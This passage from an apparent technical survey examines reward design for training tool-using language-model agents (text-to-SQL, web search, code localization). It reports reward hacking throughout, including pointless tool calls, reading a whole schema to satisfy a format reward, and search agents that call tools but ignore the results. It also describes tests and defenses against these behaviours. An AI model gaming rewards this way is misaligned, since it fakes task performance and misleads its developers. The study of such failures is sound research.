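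Another reward in the same experiments led to far too many tool calls. It compared each call with the correct operation, such as zooming in on the right region, and scored the rollout by its best match. Dong and colleagues attribute the excess to any call earning a reward. Their formula works slightly differently, since it takes the maximum and a second good match adds nothing. However, extra attempts carry no penalty and can improve the best match. If a random zoom has a 30% chance of covering the right region, five of them have a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance that at least one will. Rewarding recall over all the tables a model has opened also leaves extra attempts unpenalized.

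### Reading the whole schema in one step

Before reinforcement learning, TRUST-SQL goes through a warm-up in which it imitates successful rollouts by stronger models. Jian and colleagues tested whether the four-billion-parameter version needed it:

| Training | BIRD development set (%) | Spider test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 46.2 | 66.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.9 | 79.6 |
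| Both | 64.9 | 82.8 |

Without the warm-up, the model learned to request every table and column in its first turn and finished in about four actions. Four is the minimum for the format reward, which requires all four kinds of action. One large lookup also has fewer chances to fail and lose that reward than several small ones. The reward does not depend on how much text a lookup returns.

Jian and colleagues say that the model hacked the reward and call its scores "largely illusory". That description seems too strong for the answers. The model answered 59.9% of the BIRD questions correctly, far more than after the warm-up alone, and it had to write those queries itself. It also had to identify the right tables and columns to earn the schema reward.

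On databases of this size, reading everything may even be sensible. When Jian and colleagues gave the fully trained model the whole schema at the start, its accuracy barely changed, but it took 4.2 turns instead of 5.9 and wrote about 1,750 tokens instead of 2,830. The large lookup therefore probably didn't cause the five-point gap between the runs with and without the warm-up. A more likely cause is the missing warm-up itself, which also contained thousands of examples of correct queries.

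Whether this behaviour is a hack depends on the purpose of the training. Jian and colleagues wanted an agent that could find its way around a database too large to read, and the model did not learn to do this. But their reward did not include this goal, and their training databases were small enough that the model did not need this skill. The behaviour is a hack when judged by what the designers intended, even though the model improved at nearly everything the reward measured.

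The habit of requesting every table definition would use many tokens on a large database. If each column takes about ten tokens to list, the twenty columns of the sales database take 200 tokens, a thousand columns take 10,000, and ten thousand take 100,000. This text stays in the model's context for every later step, and adding descriptions or sample values would make it much longer. Some tools would also cut the listing short. ReEx-SQL's tool returns at most three rows, so a request for all the table definitions would show only three tables, and a model that had never learned to look further might guess the rest.

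No experiment has measured how badly this habit fails. Jian and colleagues tested the finished eight-billion-parameter model on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, and it answered 14.8% correctly. They report no result on those questions for a model trained without the warm-up, which would be needed for comparison.

### Searching without using the results

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe search agents that make valid tool calls and often answer correctly, although their reasoning does not depend on what the tools returned. They call this tool-call hacking. It arose in agents trained with the reward

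R = w · R_format + (1 − w) · R_answer

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 and the format reward checks, among other things, that tool calls are well formed. There is no separate exploration reward here. The format reward nevertheless pays for calls that look right, and the answer reward pays for correct answers even if the model remembered or guessed them.

Ma and colleagues used two tests to detect the problem. They applied both to DeepResearcher, a web-research agent, and retrained it with a larger set of tools for some of the comparisons. One test measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls over K tools:

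H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. H is 1 if the agent uses all the tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. H fell during DeepResearcher's training. The retrained agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages, so it worked mostly from titles and short snippets.

A low value of H is weak evidence of hacking, because one tool may be enough. The retrained agent scored lower than the original on five of seven question sets, which suggests that it gained little from the extra tools, but it could still have been using its search results properly. A designer would learn nothing from this test about a database agent with a single query tool.

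In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's result with the word "content" and left the surrounding format intact. DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information and stated what it would check next. An agent trained with their method noted that the result was no help and decided to try another tool. They print one example and describe the pattern as consistent, but give no failure rate.

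The same test would be easy to run on a database agent. In the sales example, the program could rename `region` to `sales_area` in everything the agent sees. An agent that reads its results would use the new name, while one that relies on memory would still write `region`. The test would be especially useful for models that have seen the same few training databases many times.

To prevent tool-call hacking, Ma and colleagues require the agent to begin each reasoning step after a tool call with a verdict, "yes" or "no", on whether the result was helpful. If the verdict is "yes", the agent must cite the passages it relies on. The training reward is the average of three parts:

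- **Citation:** each step earns +1 if the verdict and citations are consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise.
- **Sensitivity to evidence:** the program alters the tool's result and measures how the probability of a "yes" verdict changes. If the agent had said "yes", the program replaces the cited passages with irrelevant text, and the agent earns the drop in probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent had said "no", the program inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the agent earns the rise.
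- **Answer:** a mixture of two scores from judge models, one for whether the cited passages support the answer and one for whether the answer is correct. The weight shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

With the same tools, the agent trained this way beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets. On 2Wiki, whose questions require facts from several documents, a judge model marked 78.0% of its answers correct, compared with 67.4% for the retrained DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the agent's score on a set of biomedical questions only from 45.6 to 43.9, whereas the original DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

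Some of this advantage may come from a warm-up on rollouts by GPT-5, since Ma and colleagues describe no equivalent for DeepResearcher. The model reached only 41.9% on 2Wiki after the warm-up alone, but TRUST-SQL shows that a warm-up can change the effect of later reinforcement learning. Comparisons within their own method give better evidence about the rewards. Without the score for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed. Training was also steadier and ended higher when the program altered two steps per rollout instead of one.

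The new rewards also have weaknesses. An agent can earn the citation reward by citing any passage that exists. The sensitivity reward tests only the verdict, so an agent could learn to recognise relevant passages and still ignore them when it reasons. The passage inserted after a "no" may also be false, so the reward encourages the agent to accept text because it looks relevant.

### Penalties, costs and turn limits

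In nearly all of these cases, the agent lost little or nothing by making an unnecessary lookup, and the reward did not depend on whether the lookup affected the answer. The total reward showed no sign of a problem, so developers discovered the problems by reading rollouts, counting calls or altering results. Testing whether every lookup affected the answer would take a lot of compute, so most designers use simpler limits.

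The mildest defense is a penalty for duplicates, which an agent can avoid by changing a query slightly. *SQLEnv* subtracts 0.03 for a repeated action and 0.02 for every step, but random actions still earn a net reward of 0.247.

A larger penalty per lookup discourages wasteful lookups more strongly, but it also discourages cautious ones. If each lookup has a penalty of 0.02 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, checking how `region` stores its values is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct query by more than two percentage points. A penalty per lookup also does nothing to stop a model from reading the whole schema at once, since the penalty is the same however much a lookup returns. A penalty for each token returned would fix this and would also penalize the narrow search in rollout A less than the exhaustive one in rollout D.

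The most common limit is a maximum number of turns. Jian and colleagues found that TRUST-SQL improved substantially when they raised the limit during training from 8 turns to 10. When they raised it to 12, the agent took many more turns and accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that a generous limit fails to penalise redundant exploration. *Progress-SQL* (2026) also found that accuracy fell when the limit was too high, but attributes this to the growing history of queries and error messages, which may distract the model or lead it to make corrections that move queries away from the original question.

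A long history can't be harmful in itself, at least for a trained model, because TRUST-SQL worked best with a limit of 10 turns in training and 15 in use. The collapse with a training limit of 12 turns therefore seems to come from what the model learned under that limit. There is no sign that the training runs were repeated, so it is also possible that a limit of 12 would sometimes work.

Hua, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SQL-Trail*, adapt the limit to the difficulty of the question. Their agent has the schema in its prompt and may take up to ten turns. The turn reward is:

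```
R_turns = 1   if the question is simple and the agent finishes within 2 turns
          1   if the question is medium and the agent finishes within 3 turns
          1   if the question is hard, the answer is correct,
              and the agent finishes in fewer than 10 turns
          0   otherwise
```

This reward has a weight of 2 in the total, compared with 5 for a correct result. When Hua and colleagues removed it, the seven-billion-parameter agent took 3.19 turns on average instead of 2.26, and accuracy on BIRD's development set fell from 60.1% to 59.3%. The difference in accuracy is only about 12 questions, but the result suggests that most of the extra turns were unnecessary.

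On a simple question, the rule gives the agent 2 points for finishing within two turns, even if its answer is wrong. Leaving aside the smaller rewards, taking a third turn to check the answer raises the agent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. An agent that is already 60% sure therefore can't gain by checking. On a hard question, the agent gets the points only for a correct answer and has up to nine turns to find it, so it has no reason to hurry.

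Turn limits that are too strict can prevent useful work. *MARS-SQL* (2025) compared models trained with different turn limits, allowing each model ten turns at inference. The model trained with one turn reached 67.6% accuracy, and the one trained with ten reached 69.9%. A strict limit in training can therefore lower accuracy even when the model is later allowed more turns, presumably because it never learned to use them.

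The thresholds in SQL-Trail would be far too strict for an agent that starts without the schema. In the sales example, the agent needs four turns to list the tables, open the two relevant ones and submit the query. Under a two-turn limit, it could earn the turn reward only by guessing the column names or reading the entire schema in its first lookup.

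## Making the exploration reward depend on the final result

Penalties and turn limits discourage lookups directly. A designer can instead leave lookups unrestricted and add a gate, a condition that makes the exploration reward depend on whether the rollout ends in a correct answer. In TRUST-SQL, removing the gate affected accuracy more than any other reward change that Jian and colleagues tested.

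### Three kinds of gate

Let E be the exploration reward that a rollout's lookups would earn by themselves, and let C be 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. The three kinds of reward are then:

```
ungated:         E
success-gated:   C · E
failure-gated:   C · k + (1 − C) · E
```

Here k is a constant that every correct rollout receives, regardless of how it explored. The activity reward in ReEx-SQL is failure-gated with k = 1, and Jin and colleagues use a failure-gated retrieval reward for search agents. If k is 0, the ungated reward is the sum of the success-gated and failure-gated rewards. Adding a success gate therefore removes the part of the reward that failed rollouts would have earned.

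The gate determines how much exploration reward a rollout earns, and credit separation determines which tokens that reward affects. A designer can combine any of the three gates with either single-score mixing or credit separation. The two choices are easy to confuse because researchers use "decoupled" to describe both having no gate and computing a separate advantage.

A success gate also limits how much accuracy a model can gain by giving up. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, that E lies between 0 and 1, and that the program adds it with weight w. Let p* be the best achievable accuracy. The highest-scoring policy must score at least p*, because the most accurate policy already does. A policy with accuracy p can score at most p + w without a gate and p(1 + w) with a success gate, so the accuracy of the highest-scoring policy satisfies:

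```
ungated:         p ≥ p* − w
success-gated:   p ≥ p* / (1 + w)
```

On hard questions with p* = 20% and w = 0.25, the highest-scoring policy under an ungated reward might answer no questions correctly, whereas under a success gate it must answer at least 16% correctly. These are worst cases, and GRPO does not maximise expected reward exactly, but they show why the gate matters most when correct answers are rare.

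### What the gate changed in TRUST-SQL

Jian and colleagues trained their database agent with credit separation and three versions of the schema reward. The results are for BIRD's development set:

| Schema reward | Execution accuracy (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ungated | 52.7 | 6.71 |
| Exact match, success-gated | 64.5 | 5.64 |
| Graded match, success-gated | 64.0 | 5.03 |

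The success gate raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 180 questions. The ungated version scored well below the 60.9% that the agent reached without any schema reward, so a designer who had tried only that version would have concluded that exploration rewards are harmful.

The method works best when its exploration reward requires correct execution, which doesn't fit the way the paper presents the method. The default schema reward is zero whenever the query returns the wrong result, so the two rewards are separate only in the tokens they apply to. Yet the abstract states that the masked advantages "isolate exploration rewards from execution outcomes", and the paper describes the two tracks as giving exploration a signal that does not depend on errors in the query.

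If the proposal includes everything needed, the graded reward rises in steps from 0.1 to 1 with the weighted average of table precision and column precision. In the sales example, with equal weights, a proposal with both needed tables and one extra column has an average precision of (1 + 5/6) / 2 ≈ 0.92 and earns 0.8. Proposing the whole schema earns 0.1. Jian and colleagues suggest that this reward did slightly worse because it pulls the model towards both complete recall and fewer columns. But the difference from exact match is only seven or eight questions, and the graded version took fewer turns, so the results don't show that either is better. The researchers did not try a graded reward without the gate.

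### Why rewarding failed rollouts hurt

Jian and colleagues conclude that an ungated reward encourages redundant exploration. The agent took about one more turn on average, which supports their description of its behaviour, but it is less clear why the reward would cause this. Exact match does not increase with the number of lookups, and a proposal with unnecessary columns earns nothing. Extra lookups may help the model check its proposal, but they can also do that with a success gate. The main difference is that, without the gate, a model that spends its turns on the schema and then writes a poor query still receives the full schema reward.

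A second explanation concerns groups in which every query fails. Suppose all eight queries run but return wrong results, and their format rewards are equal. The outcome advantages are then zero. A success-gated schema reward is also zero for all eight rollouts, so the group has no effect. An ungated reward still varies if some proposals match and others don't, so the model is updated for its exploration but not for its queries. This may damage query writing because the same weights are used for both. Wang and colleagues saw answers collapse in this way when they trained a search agent on retrieval alone.

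TRUST-SQL's training set probably contains many such groups. Jian and colleagues filtered out easy questions but kept those that the model never answered correctly. Some of these questions may have faulty gold queries, so that a correct query counts as a failure. On those questions, the ungated reward would train the model to find the tables that the faulty query uses.

Both explanations may reflect the amount of exploration training. Suppose half the rollouts on a hard question propose the right schema, and one in twenty of those leads to a correct query. In a group of eight rollouts, the ungated rewards differ 99% of the time, whereas at least one rollout earns the success-gated reward only 1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 18% of the time. Normalisation gives the schema rewards a full-sized advantage whenever they differ, so removing the gate trains exploration far more often at the same λ. Removing the gate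 may therefore have much the same effect as raising λ to 0.375, which produced a similar failure.

Two more training runs could separate these possibilities. The first would keep the reward ungated and reduce λ. If accuracy recovered, the problem was too much exploration training. The second would keep λ at 0.25 but ignore the schema reward in groups without a correct query. If accuracy recovered, those groups caused the problem. Jian and colleagues report neither run, so their result is good evidence against their ungated reward at λ = 0.25 but weaker evidence against ungated rewards in general.

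### The five rollouts with each gate

The table shows the advantages for exploration tokens in the question about the North region, with exact match, credit separation and λ = 0.25.

| Rollout | Outcome only | Ungated | Success-gated | Failure-gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good search, correct query | +1.21 | +1.51 | +1.71 | +1.41 |
| B: good search, wrong query | −0.65 | −0.34 | −0.77 | −0.45 |
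| C: incomplete search, wrong query | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| D: whole schema, correct query | +1.21 | +1.00 | +1.08 | +1.41 |
| E: incomplete search, query fails | −1.11 | −1.32 | −1.24 | −1.42 |

With the success gate, only A earns the schema reward. Its schema advantage is +2, the others each have −0.5, and a quarter of each advantage goes to the exploration tokens. B and C are again indistinguishable, as they were with the outcome reward alone, but A is now ahead of D. The failure gate instead separates B from C and leaves A and D equal.

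A success gate therefore rewards efficient exploration among successful rollouts but gives no credit for a good search followed by a bad query. It even lowers B's score from −0.65 to −0.77, because B misses a reward that A received for the same lookups. The average score for those lookups across the two rollouts is still higher, at +0.47 compared with +0.28 under the outcome reward alone.

The schema reward encourages economy in the proposal, and only indirectly in the lookups. If D had read all five tables but proposed only the two it needed, it would have earned the same schema reward as A. This is consistent with the run without a warm-up, in which the model learned to read the whole schema at once.

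A success gate also makes credit separation less important. Under ungated mixing, B's wrong query had an advantage of only −0.27. With a success gate, mixing gives it −0.66, almost the same as the outcome reward alone. The remaining difference is among correct rollouts, where mixing gives D's correct query +0.94 and A's +1.45, although both should get the same credit.

### A gate that guessing can pass

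Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained language models to judge which of two long answers is better. Before deciding, the judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. Its reward is

R = R_judgement + 1[the judgement is correct] · λ · R_tool

where R_tool rewards choosing the right search tool and λ is 0.5. In the ablation, a judge trained only on its final decisions avoided the tools and became noticeably less accurate. Hu and colleagues call this "lazy searching". Without the gate, the judge searched excessively during both training and evaluation.

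Choosing the right tool is much easier than judging the answers, since a medical question obviously calls for the medical search. An ungated tool reward therefore lets the model earn some reward before it can do the main task. Making that reward depend on the final decision excludes only about half of the rollouts in which the judge searches correctly and then guesses, because there are only two possible decisions. The same gate excludes far more bad rollouts in text-to-SQL, where a guessed query rarely returns the right result.

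Doubling λ with the gate in place made no significant difference to accuracy (89.6% compared with 86.9%). This suggests that the over-searching came from rewarding wrong judgements, and that a large tool reward is not harmful by itself. In TRUST-SQL, however, a 50% increase in λ was enough to stop a gated reward from working. Hu and colleagues use training curves to describe the effect of removing the gate and give no accuracy for that version, so the experiment shows that behaviour changed but not how much this reduced accuracy.

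### Choosing between correct programs

Code generation provides a clearer comparison, although the extra reward is for reasoning and the model looks nothing up. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, train a model to reason about a programming problem and then write a solution (an earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO). A separate reward model gives the reasoning a score between 0 and 1, and the total reward is

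R = R_format + R_tests + 1[all tests pass] · R_reasoning

Fan and colleagues had a larger model improve some pieces of reasoning and insert subtle errors into others, then trained the reward model to score the better version higher. Its scores are noisy. On 219 pairs that the researchers checked by hand, it scored the better reasoning higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task is difficult, since GPT-4-Turbo was right only 63.7% of the time.

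The gated reward still improved scores. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% over a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on format and tests alone, and 58.5% with the reasoning reward. For another model, with four billion parameters, the average on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 32.5% to 36.1%.

Fan and colleagues also tried two weaker conditions during the first 500 training steps. One added the reasoning score to every rollout's reward. The other multiplied it by the share of tests the program passed, so a program that passed nine tests out of ten kept 90% of its reasoning reward. Both did worse than the strict gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the programs stopped improving, whereas with the gate it rose gradually as the programs got better.

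These results agree with a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, which finds that scores for individual reasoning steps are often useful for choosing among finished answers but less reliable in reinforcement learning, where noisy scores make reward hacking more likely. A gate limits the model's opportunities to exploit the score, because reasoning that scores well earns nothing if the program fails. It doesn't make the score more accurate.

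The gate also lets the model learn from groups in which every program is correct. The outcome rewards are then equal, but the reasoning scores differ, so the model still learns to prefer some correct solutions to others. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the reasoning reward used 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained without it and was more accurate. As in the comparison of A and D, the reward favors efficiency among successful attempts.

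ReCode gives every token the same advantage, so in such a group it makes some correct programs less likely. A similar effect was the suggested explanation for TRUST-SQL's poor result with mixing. ReCode's success is evidence against that explanation as a general rule, but the two rewards differ. Better reasoning plausibly leads to better programs, while a proposal with one unnecessary column can lead to an equally good query.

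### Keeping lookups in use until they help

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) study a model that can consult a mathematics textbook while it writes a proof. It can read the table of contents, search for keywords and open sections. A judge model compares the finished proof with a hidden reference solution, and the reward is r = 1 for a correct proof and −1 for an incorrect one. The full reward at training step n is

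Rₙ = r + βₙ · 1[the proof is correct] · 1[at least one lookup succeeded]

The bonus βₙ falls from 1 to 0.25 over 50 steps. Kong and colleagues combine this success gate with credit for individual rounds, each consisting of some reasoning and a lookup. A frozen copy of the original model labels every round, giving harmful ones a score of 0.5 and all others a score of 1. If A is the advantage of the whole rollout, cₜ the score for round t and c̄ the average score weighted by tokens, the advantage of that round is

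Aₜ = A + |A| · (cₜ − c̄)

For example, suppose a successful rollout has A = 1 and three equally long rounds with scores of 1, 1 and 0.5. The first two rounds get 1.17 and the harmful third round gets 0.67. The average stays at 1, so the labels only redistribute the credit among the rounds.

The researchers tested each version on 626 problems, with four attempts at each:

| Training | Correct proofs (%) | Rollouts with a lookup (%) | Lookups per rollout |
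|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 36.9 | 1.5 |
| Correctness only | 74.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| With round credit | 76.2 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| With bonus | 77.0 | 79.9 | 5.9 |
| With both | 79.5 | 58.4 | 3.0 |

Training on correctness alone almost eliminated lookups and still produced most of the improvement. Adding only the bonus restored lookups, increasing them about twentyfold, but raised accuracy by just 2.1 points. Adding round credit as well halved the number of lookups and raised accuracy by another 2.5 points, so many of the earlier lookups were probably unnecessary.

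The bonus has the same basic form as the DeepEyes bonus, which led models to make pointless calls after reaching an answer. Kong and colleagues provide better evidence that their model used what it read. Without the textbook, the fully trained model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.7%. When they removed nine sections around the source of each problem, its accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 79.8% when they removed nine other sections. If the model made lookups only for the bonus, its accuracy would not depend on which sections were missing.

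The experiment also gives unusually direct support for the chicken-and-egg problem. Before training, the model solved 55.7% of the problems without a textbook and 51.5% with access to one. Outcome-only training then reduced its use of the textbook, as expected if lookups were initially unhelpful. After training with the bonus and round credit, access to the textbook raised the solve rate by 7.8 points. However, the early difference may come partly from the unfamiliar tool format. Kong and colleagues also did not compare the gated bonus with an ungated one or the falling bonus with a constant one.

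### Different rewards after success and failure

Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *FATHOM-DEEPRESEARCH*, reward economy when an answer is correct and new information when it is wrong. Their web-search agent has one tool for finding pages and another for asking questions about a page. A judge model labels each call as new or redundant, and one extra check of a fact on another page still counts as new. The reward, leaving out up to 0.1 for correct formatting, is

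```
correct answer:   max(1 − ρ, 0.5)
wrong answer:     0.2 · min(1, ΔS / 8) + 0.2 · min(1, ΔQ / 16)
```

Here ρ is the share of calls that were redundant, ΔS is the number of new searches minus the number of redundant ones, and ΔQ is the same difference for questions about pages. A correct rollout with 30% redundant calls earns 0.7. A wrong one with six new searches, ten new questions and no repetition earns 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275. Even with the formatting reward, wrong rollouts earn at most 0.5 and correct ones earn at least 0.5.

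This reward can in principle distinguish A from D and B from C, but the labels measure novelty more than relevance. A failed database agent that opened `staff` would earn as much as one that opened `customers`, if both tables were new. The cap keeps a failed run from earning more than a successful one, but a model that is likely to fail can still raise its reward by collecting more information than it needs. A model must make eight new searches and ask sixteen new questions to earn the full reward for a wrong answer.

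Singh and colleagues compare the reward with an ordinary outcome-and-format reward in the second stage of training:

| Reward | SimpleQA (%) | FRAMES (%) | WebWalker (%) | Seal0 (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and format | 88.2 | 58.2 | 43.2 | 21.6 | 5,500 |
| Different rewards after success and failure | 90.0 | 64.8 | 50.0 | 22.5 | 14,500 |

The largest gains are on FRAMES and WebWalker, which require information from several sources or pages. These gains come with rollouts about 2.6 times as long. The longer searches may have been worthwhile on these tasks, but the experiment tests both halves of the reward together, so it can't show whether the gains came from discouraging repetition after success or from rewarding new information after failure.

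### When no rollout succeeds

A success gate gives no signal on the questions where exploration most needs help, because every gated reward is zero when every query fails. With eight rollouts and a 1% chance of success in each, this happens 92% of the time. The original argument for an exploration reward was that good searches often go unrewarded early in training, and a success gate does not fix this. TRUST-SQL's 3.6-point gain over the outcome reward is therefore poor evidence that unrewarded searches were the problem. The gain more likely came from teaching the model to prefer some successful rollouts to others.

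A large bonus early in training partly solves the problem. In the textbook experiment, the bonus starts at 0.5 times the reward gap between a correct and an incorrect answer and falls to 0.125 times that gap. If lookups initially reduce success from 55.7% to 51.5%, rollouts with lookups still earn more on average, because 0.515 × 1.5 ≈ 0.77 exceeds 0.557. But a gated bonus raises the average reward in proportion to the success rate. In the earlier sales example, lookups led to a correct query 5% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A bonus of 0.5 would raise the average for lookups only to 0.075, still below the 0.08 for guessing.

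A warm-up reduces the problem by raising the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. The small TRUST-SQL model scored 29.3% on BIRD's development set before its warm-up and 46.2% afterwards. For a question with exactly those success rates, the chance that all eight rollouts fail would drop from about 6% to 0.7%. Success rates vary widely across real questions, and some remain at zero after any warm-up, but fewer groups contain only failed rollouts.

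Singh and colleagues also keep the most recent successful rollout for each question in a replay buffer. If every new rollout fails, the program replaces one of them with the stored success. With their groups of five and a reward of 1 or 0, the stored rollout gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. A success-gated exploration reward could also work in such a group. But the method can't help with a question that the model has never answered correctly. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that reusing old successes made it harder for the agent to learn longer searches.

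Rewarding exploration after failure is the only one of these remedies that works on questions with no successes, but it brings back the risk that the gate was meant to remove. For a database agent, a cautious version would use the success-gated reward in most groups and reward exact matches after wrong queries only when the whole group had failed, with a much smaller λ. This would give credit to a search like B's when the group had no rollout like A to reinforce it. If accuracy fell even with the smaller weight, that would support the suspicion that TRUST-SQL's ungated reward failed because of such groups.

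## Training exploration in its own stage or its own model

A designer who wants to reward good searches even after wrong answers can also keep the search reward and the answer reward out of the same training step. The designer can train one model first on searching and then on answering, or train one model only to search and let a second model use what it finds. The best experiment on separate stages comes from question answering, and most experiments on separate models come from software repair.

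### Search first, answers later

Wang and colleagues, who had found many flawed searches in agents trained on answers alone, designed a two-stage method called DeSA, short for Decoupling Search-and-Answering. Its rewards are:

```
stage 1:   R = 1[a correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text]
stage 2:   R = 1[the final answer exactly matches a correct answer]
```

The stage 1 reward is ungated, and stage 2 continues training the model from stage 1. In both stages, the agent can take up to four turns, and each search returns three passages from Wikipedia.

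Answers eventually collapse under the search reward alone, so Wang and colleagues track exact match during stage 1 without rewarding it, and start stage 2 from the last checkpoint before exact match falls. When they started from a later checkpoint, the model needed much more training to recover its ability to answer, and training was less stable.

The results for the three-billion-parameter model show what each stage contributed:

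| Training | Flawed rollouts (%) | Search results contained the answer (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 23.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| DeSA, after stage 1 | 14.6 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| DeSA, after both stages | 7.0 | 64.5 | 40.3 |

The share of flawed rollouts halved during stage 2, and the searches found the answer slightly more often, even though this stage no longer rewards searching. This fits the chicken-and-egg argument. Once a model searches reasonably well, good searches lead to correct answers often enough for the outcome reward to reinforce them. The agent trained only on answers had the same outcome reward but did not start with this search skill, and its flawed rollouts remained three times as common. However, Wang and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint before training collapsed, so the results do not show that the skill would last through a much longer second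 stage.

The paper's headline gains of 8.0% for the smaller model and 5.6% for the larger one are relative. In absolute terms, average exact match over seven datasets rose from 33.6% to 36.3% for the smaller model and from 39.6% to 41.8% for the larger. (These averages give each dataset equal weight, which may be why they differ from the figures in the table.)

About 60% of the smaller model's gain comes from one dataset, Bamboogle, where its score rose by 11.5 points. Without Bamboogle, its average gain is 1.3 points. The larger model improved on all six other datasets, by 2.7 points on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method helps small models more, but this conclusion depends on Bamboogle.

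### Two stages or one

Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model with several variants of the method. The last column below leaves out Bamboogle:

| Training | Average exact match (%) | Without Bamboogle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33.6 | 35.3 |
| One stage, half search reward and half answer reward | 35.0 | 35.7 |
| Two stages, with a penalty for flawed searches | 34.7 | 35.4 |
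| Two stages, rewarding the share of documents with the answer | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| Two stages, simple search reward | 36.3 | 36.6 |

Combining the two rewards in a single stage produced about half of the full gain, and separating the stages added roughly another point. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting pressures in the mixed reward. The mixed reward still did better than the outcome reward alone, whereas the same kind of mixing made TRUST-SQL worse. All these differences are small, and each configuration has only one reported result.

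The penalty reduced flawed searches to 5.1% after stage 1, compared with 14.6% without it. But after about 40 steps, the model trained with the penalty found the answer less often. It may have learned to avoid risky searches as well as useless ones.

Rewarding the share of retrieved documents that contain the answer worked about as well as the simple reward on questions that need one fact, but worse on questions that combine several. This is probably because the early searches for such questions look for intermediate facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, an agent may first have to find the director's name, and the pages that give the name may not mention the birthplace. Each search that returns pages without the answer lowers the share, but it doesn't change the simple reward as long as a later search finds the answer.

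All the two-stage variants train searching before answering. Wang and colleagues did not try the reverse order, so their results show that this order works but not that it is best.

### Why the ungated reward helped

An ungated exploration reward made TRUST-SQL far less accurate than the outcome reward alone did, but a similar reward helped here. No experiment has shown why the results differ, so any explanation is partly conjecture.

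The single-stage version did better than training on answers alone, even though it also rewards searches that end in wrong answers and has no later stage to correct them. A later stage may still help correct them, because it trains the model on answers after the search reward has ended.

The limits on turns and passages may also help, because they stop the agent from earning the reward by retrieving everything. A designer could test this by returning more passages per search and checking whether the model starts to send vague queries. But TRUST-SQL's exact-match reward was already zero for a proposal with extra tables, so the lack of a limit probably does not explain its failure.

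After both stages, the smaller model's search results contained the answer to 64.5% of the questions, but the model answered only 40.3% correctly. These results give little support to the possible explanation that the task is different because a model can copy an answer out of a passage but still has to write a query once it knows the tables.

A more plausible difference is reward quality. In question answering, both rewards check for the same correct answer, and any passage that contains it counts. TRUST-SQL's schema reward inherits any errors in the gold query and rejects valid alternatives. If this is the reason, a separate search stage for a database agent would need a better search reward as well as a good switching point.

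### Why software repair divides into two jobs

DeSA still uses the same weights for searching and answering, so training on one can affect the other. Using two models avoids this problem, but only if the task has a natural point where one model can hand over to the other. In software repair, that point comes between finding the code responsible for a fault and editing it. The agent starts with a description of the fault and searches a repository that may be far too large to read. The search produces a short list of files and functions, which is easy to pass on as text.

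Training a model to find code also takes far fewer resources than training it to edit code. In *One Tool Is Enough*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that a bug often has several valid fixes, so a program can judge a fix reliably only by running tests in an environment set up for that repository. A program can judge a list of locations just by comparing names. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the ready-made environments for SWE-bench are one to three gigabytes each and take minutes to download. Their search model only reads code, so they replaced the environments with plain copies of the repository that are ready in milliseconds.

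Existing training methods reflect this division. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend test results as the main reward for agents that resolve issues and ranking scores for models that locate bugs. Designers have less reason to split the work in text-to-SQL, because running a query takes little enough compute that they can train the whole process. TRUST-SQL's proposal could still serve as a hand-over between two models.

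A model that only searches gives a list of locations as its final answer, so the reward for that list is an outcome reward for the search model, even though it is an exploration reward for the whole system. The reward is ungated, because the search model receives it whether or not the bug is repaired. But it can't reinforce bad repairs, because the search model doesn't write any.

### Models trained only to find code

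Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCOUT*, train search models that use nothing but an ordinary command-line terminal. They take the correct locations from the patch that fixed each issue, and the reward is the sum of three F1 scores:

R = F1(files) + F1(classes) + F1(functions)

For example, one issue in the web framework Django required changes to two methods, `TruncDate.as_sql` and `TruncTime.as_sql`, in a single file. An agent that found only the first method would score 1 for files and 2/3 each for classes and functions, for a total of 2.33 out of 3. The 14-billion-parameter CodeScout model found both methods with three commands. It searched for `TruncDate`, read the first 500 lines of the file that defines it, and searched for the name of one function used there.

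Sutawika and colleagues drew their training issues from 128 repositories, none of which appear in the tests. They trained the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models directly with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, could hardly do the task, so they first trained it to imitate 4,000 perfect rollouts from the largest model.

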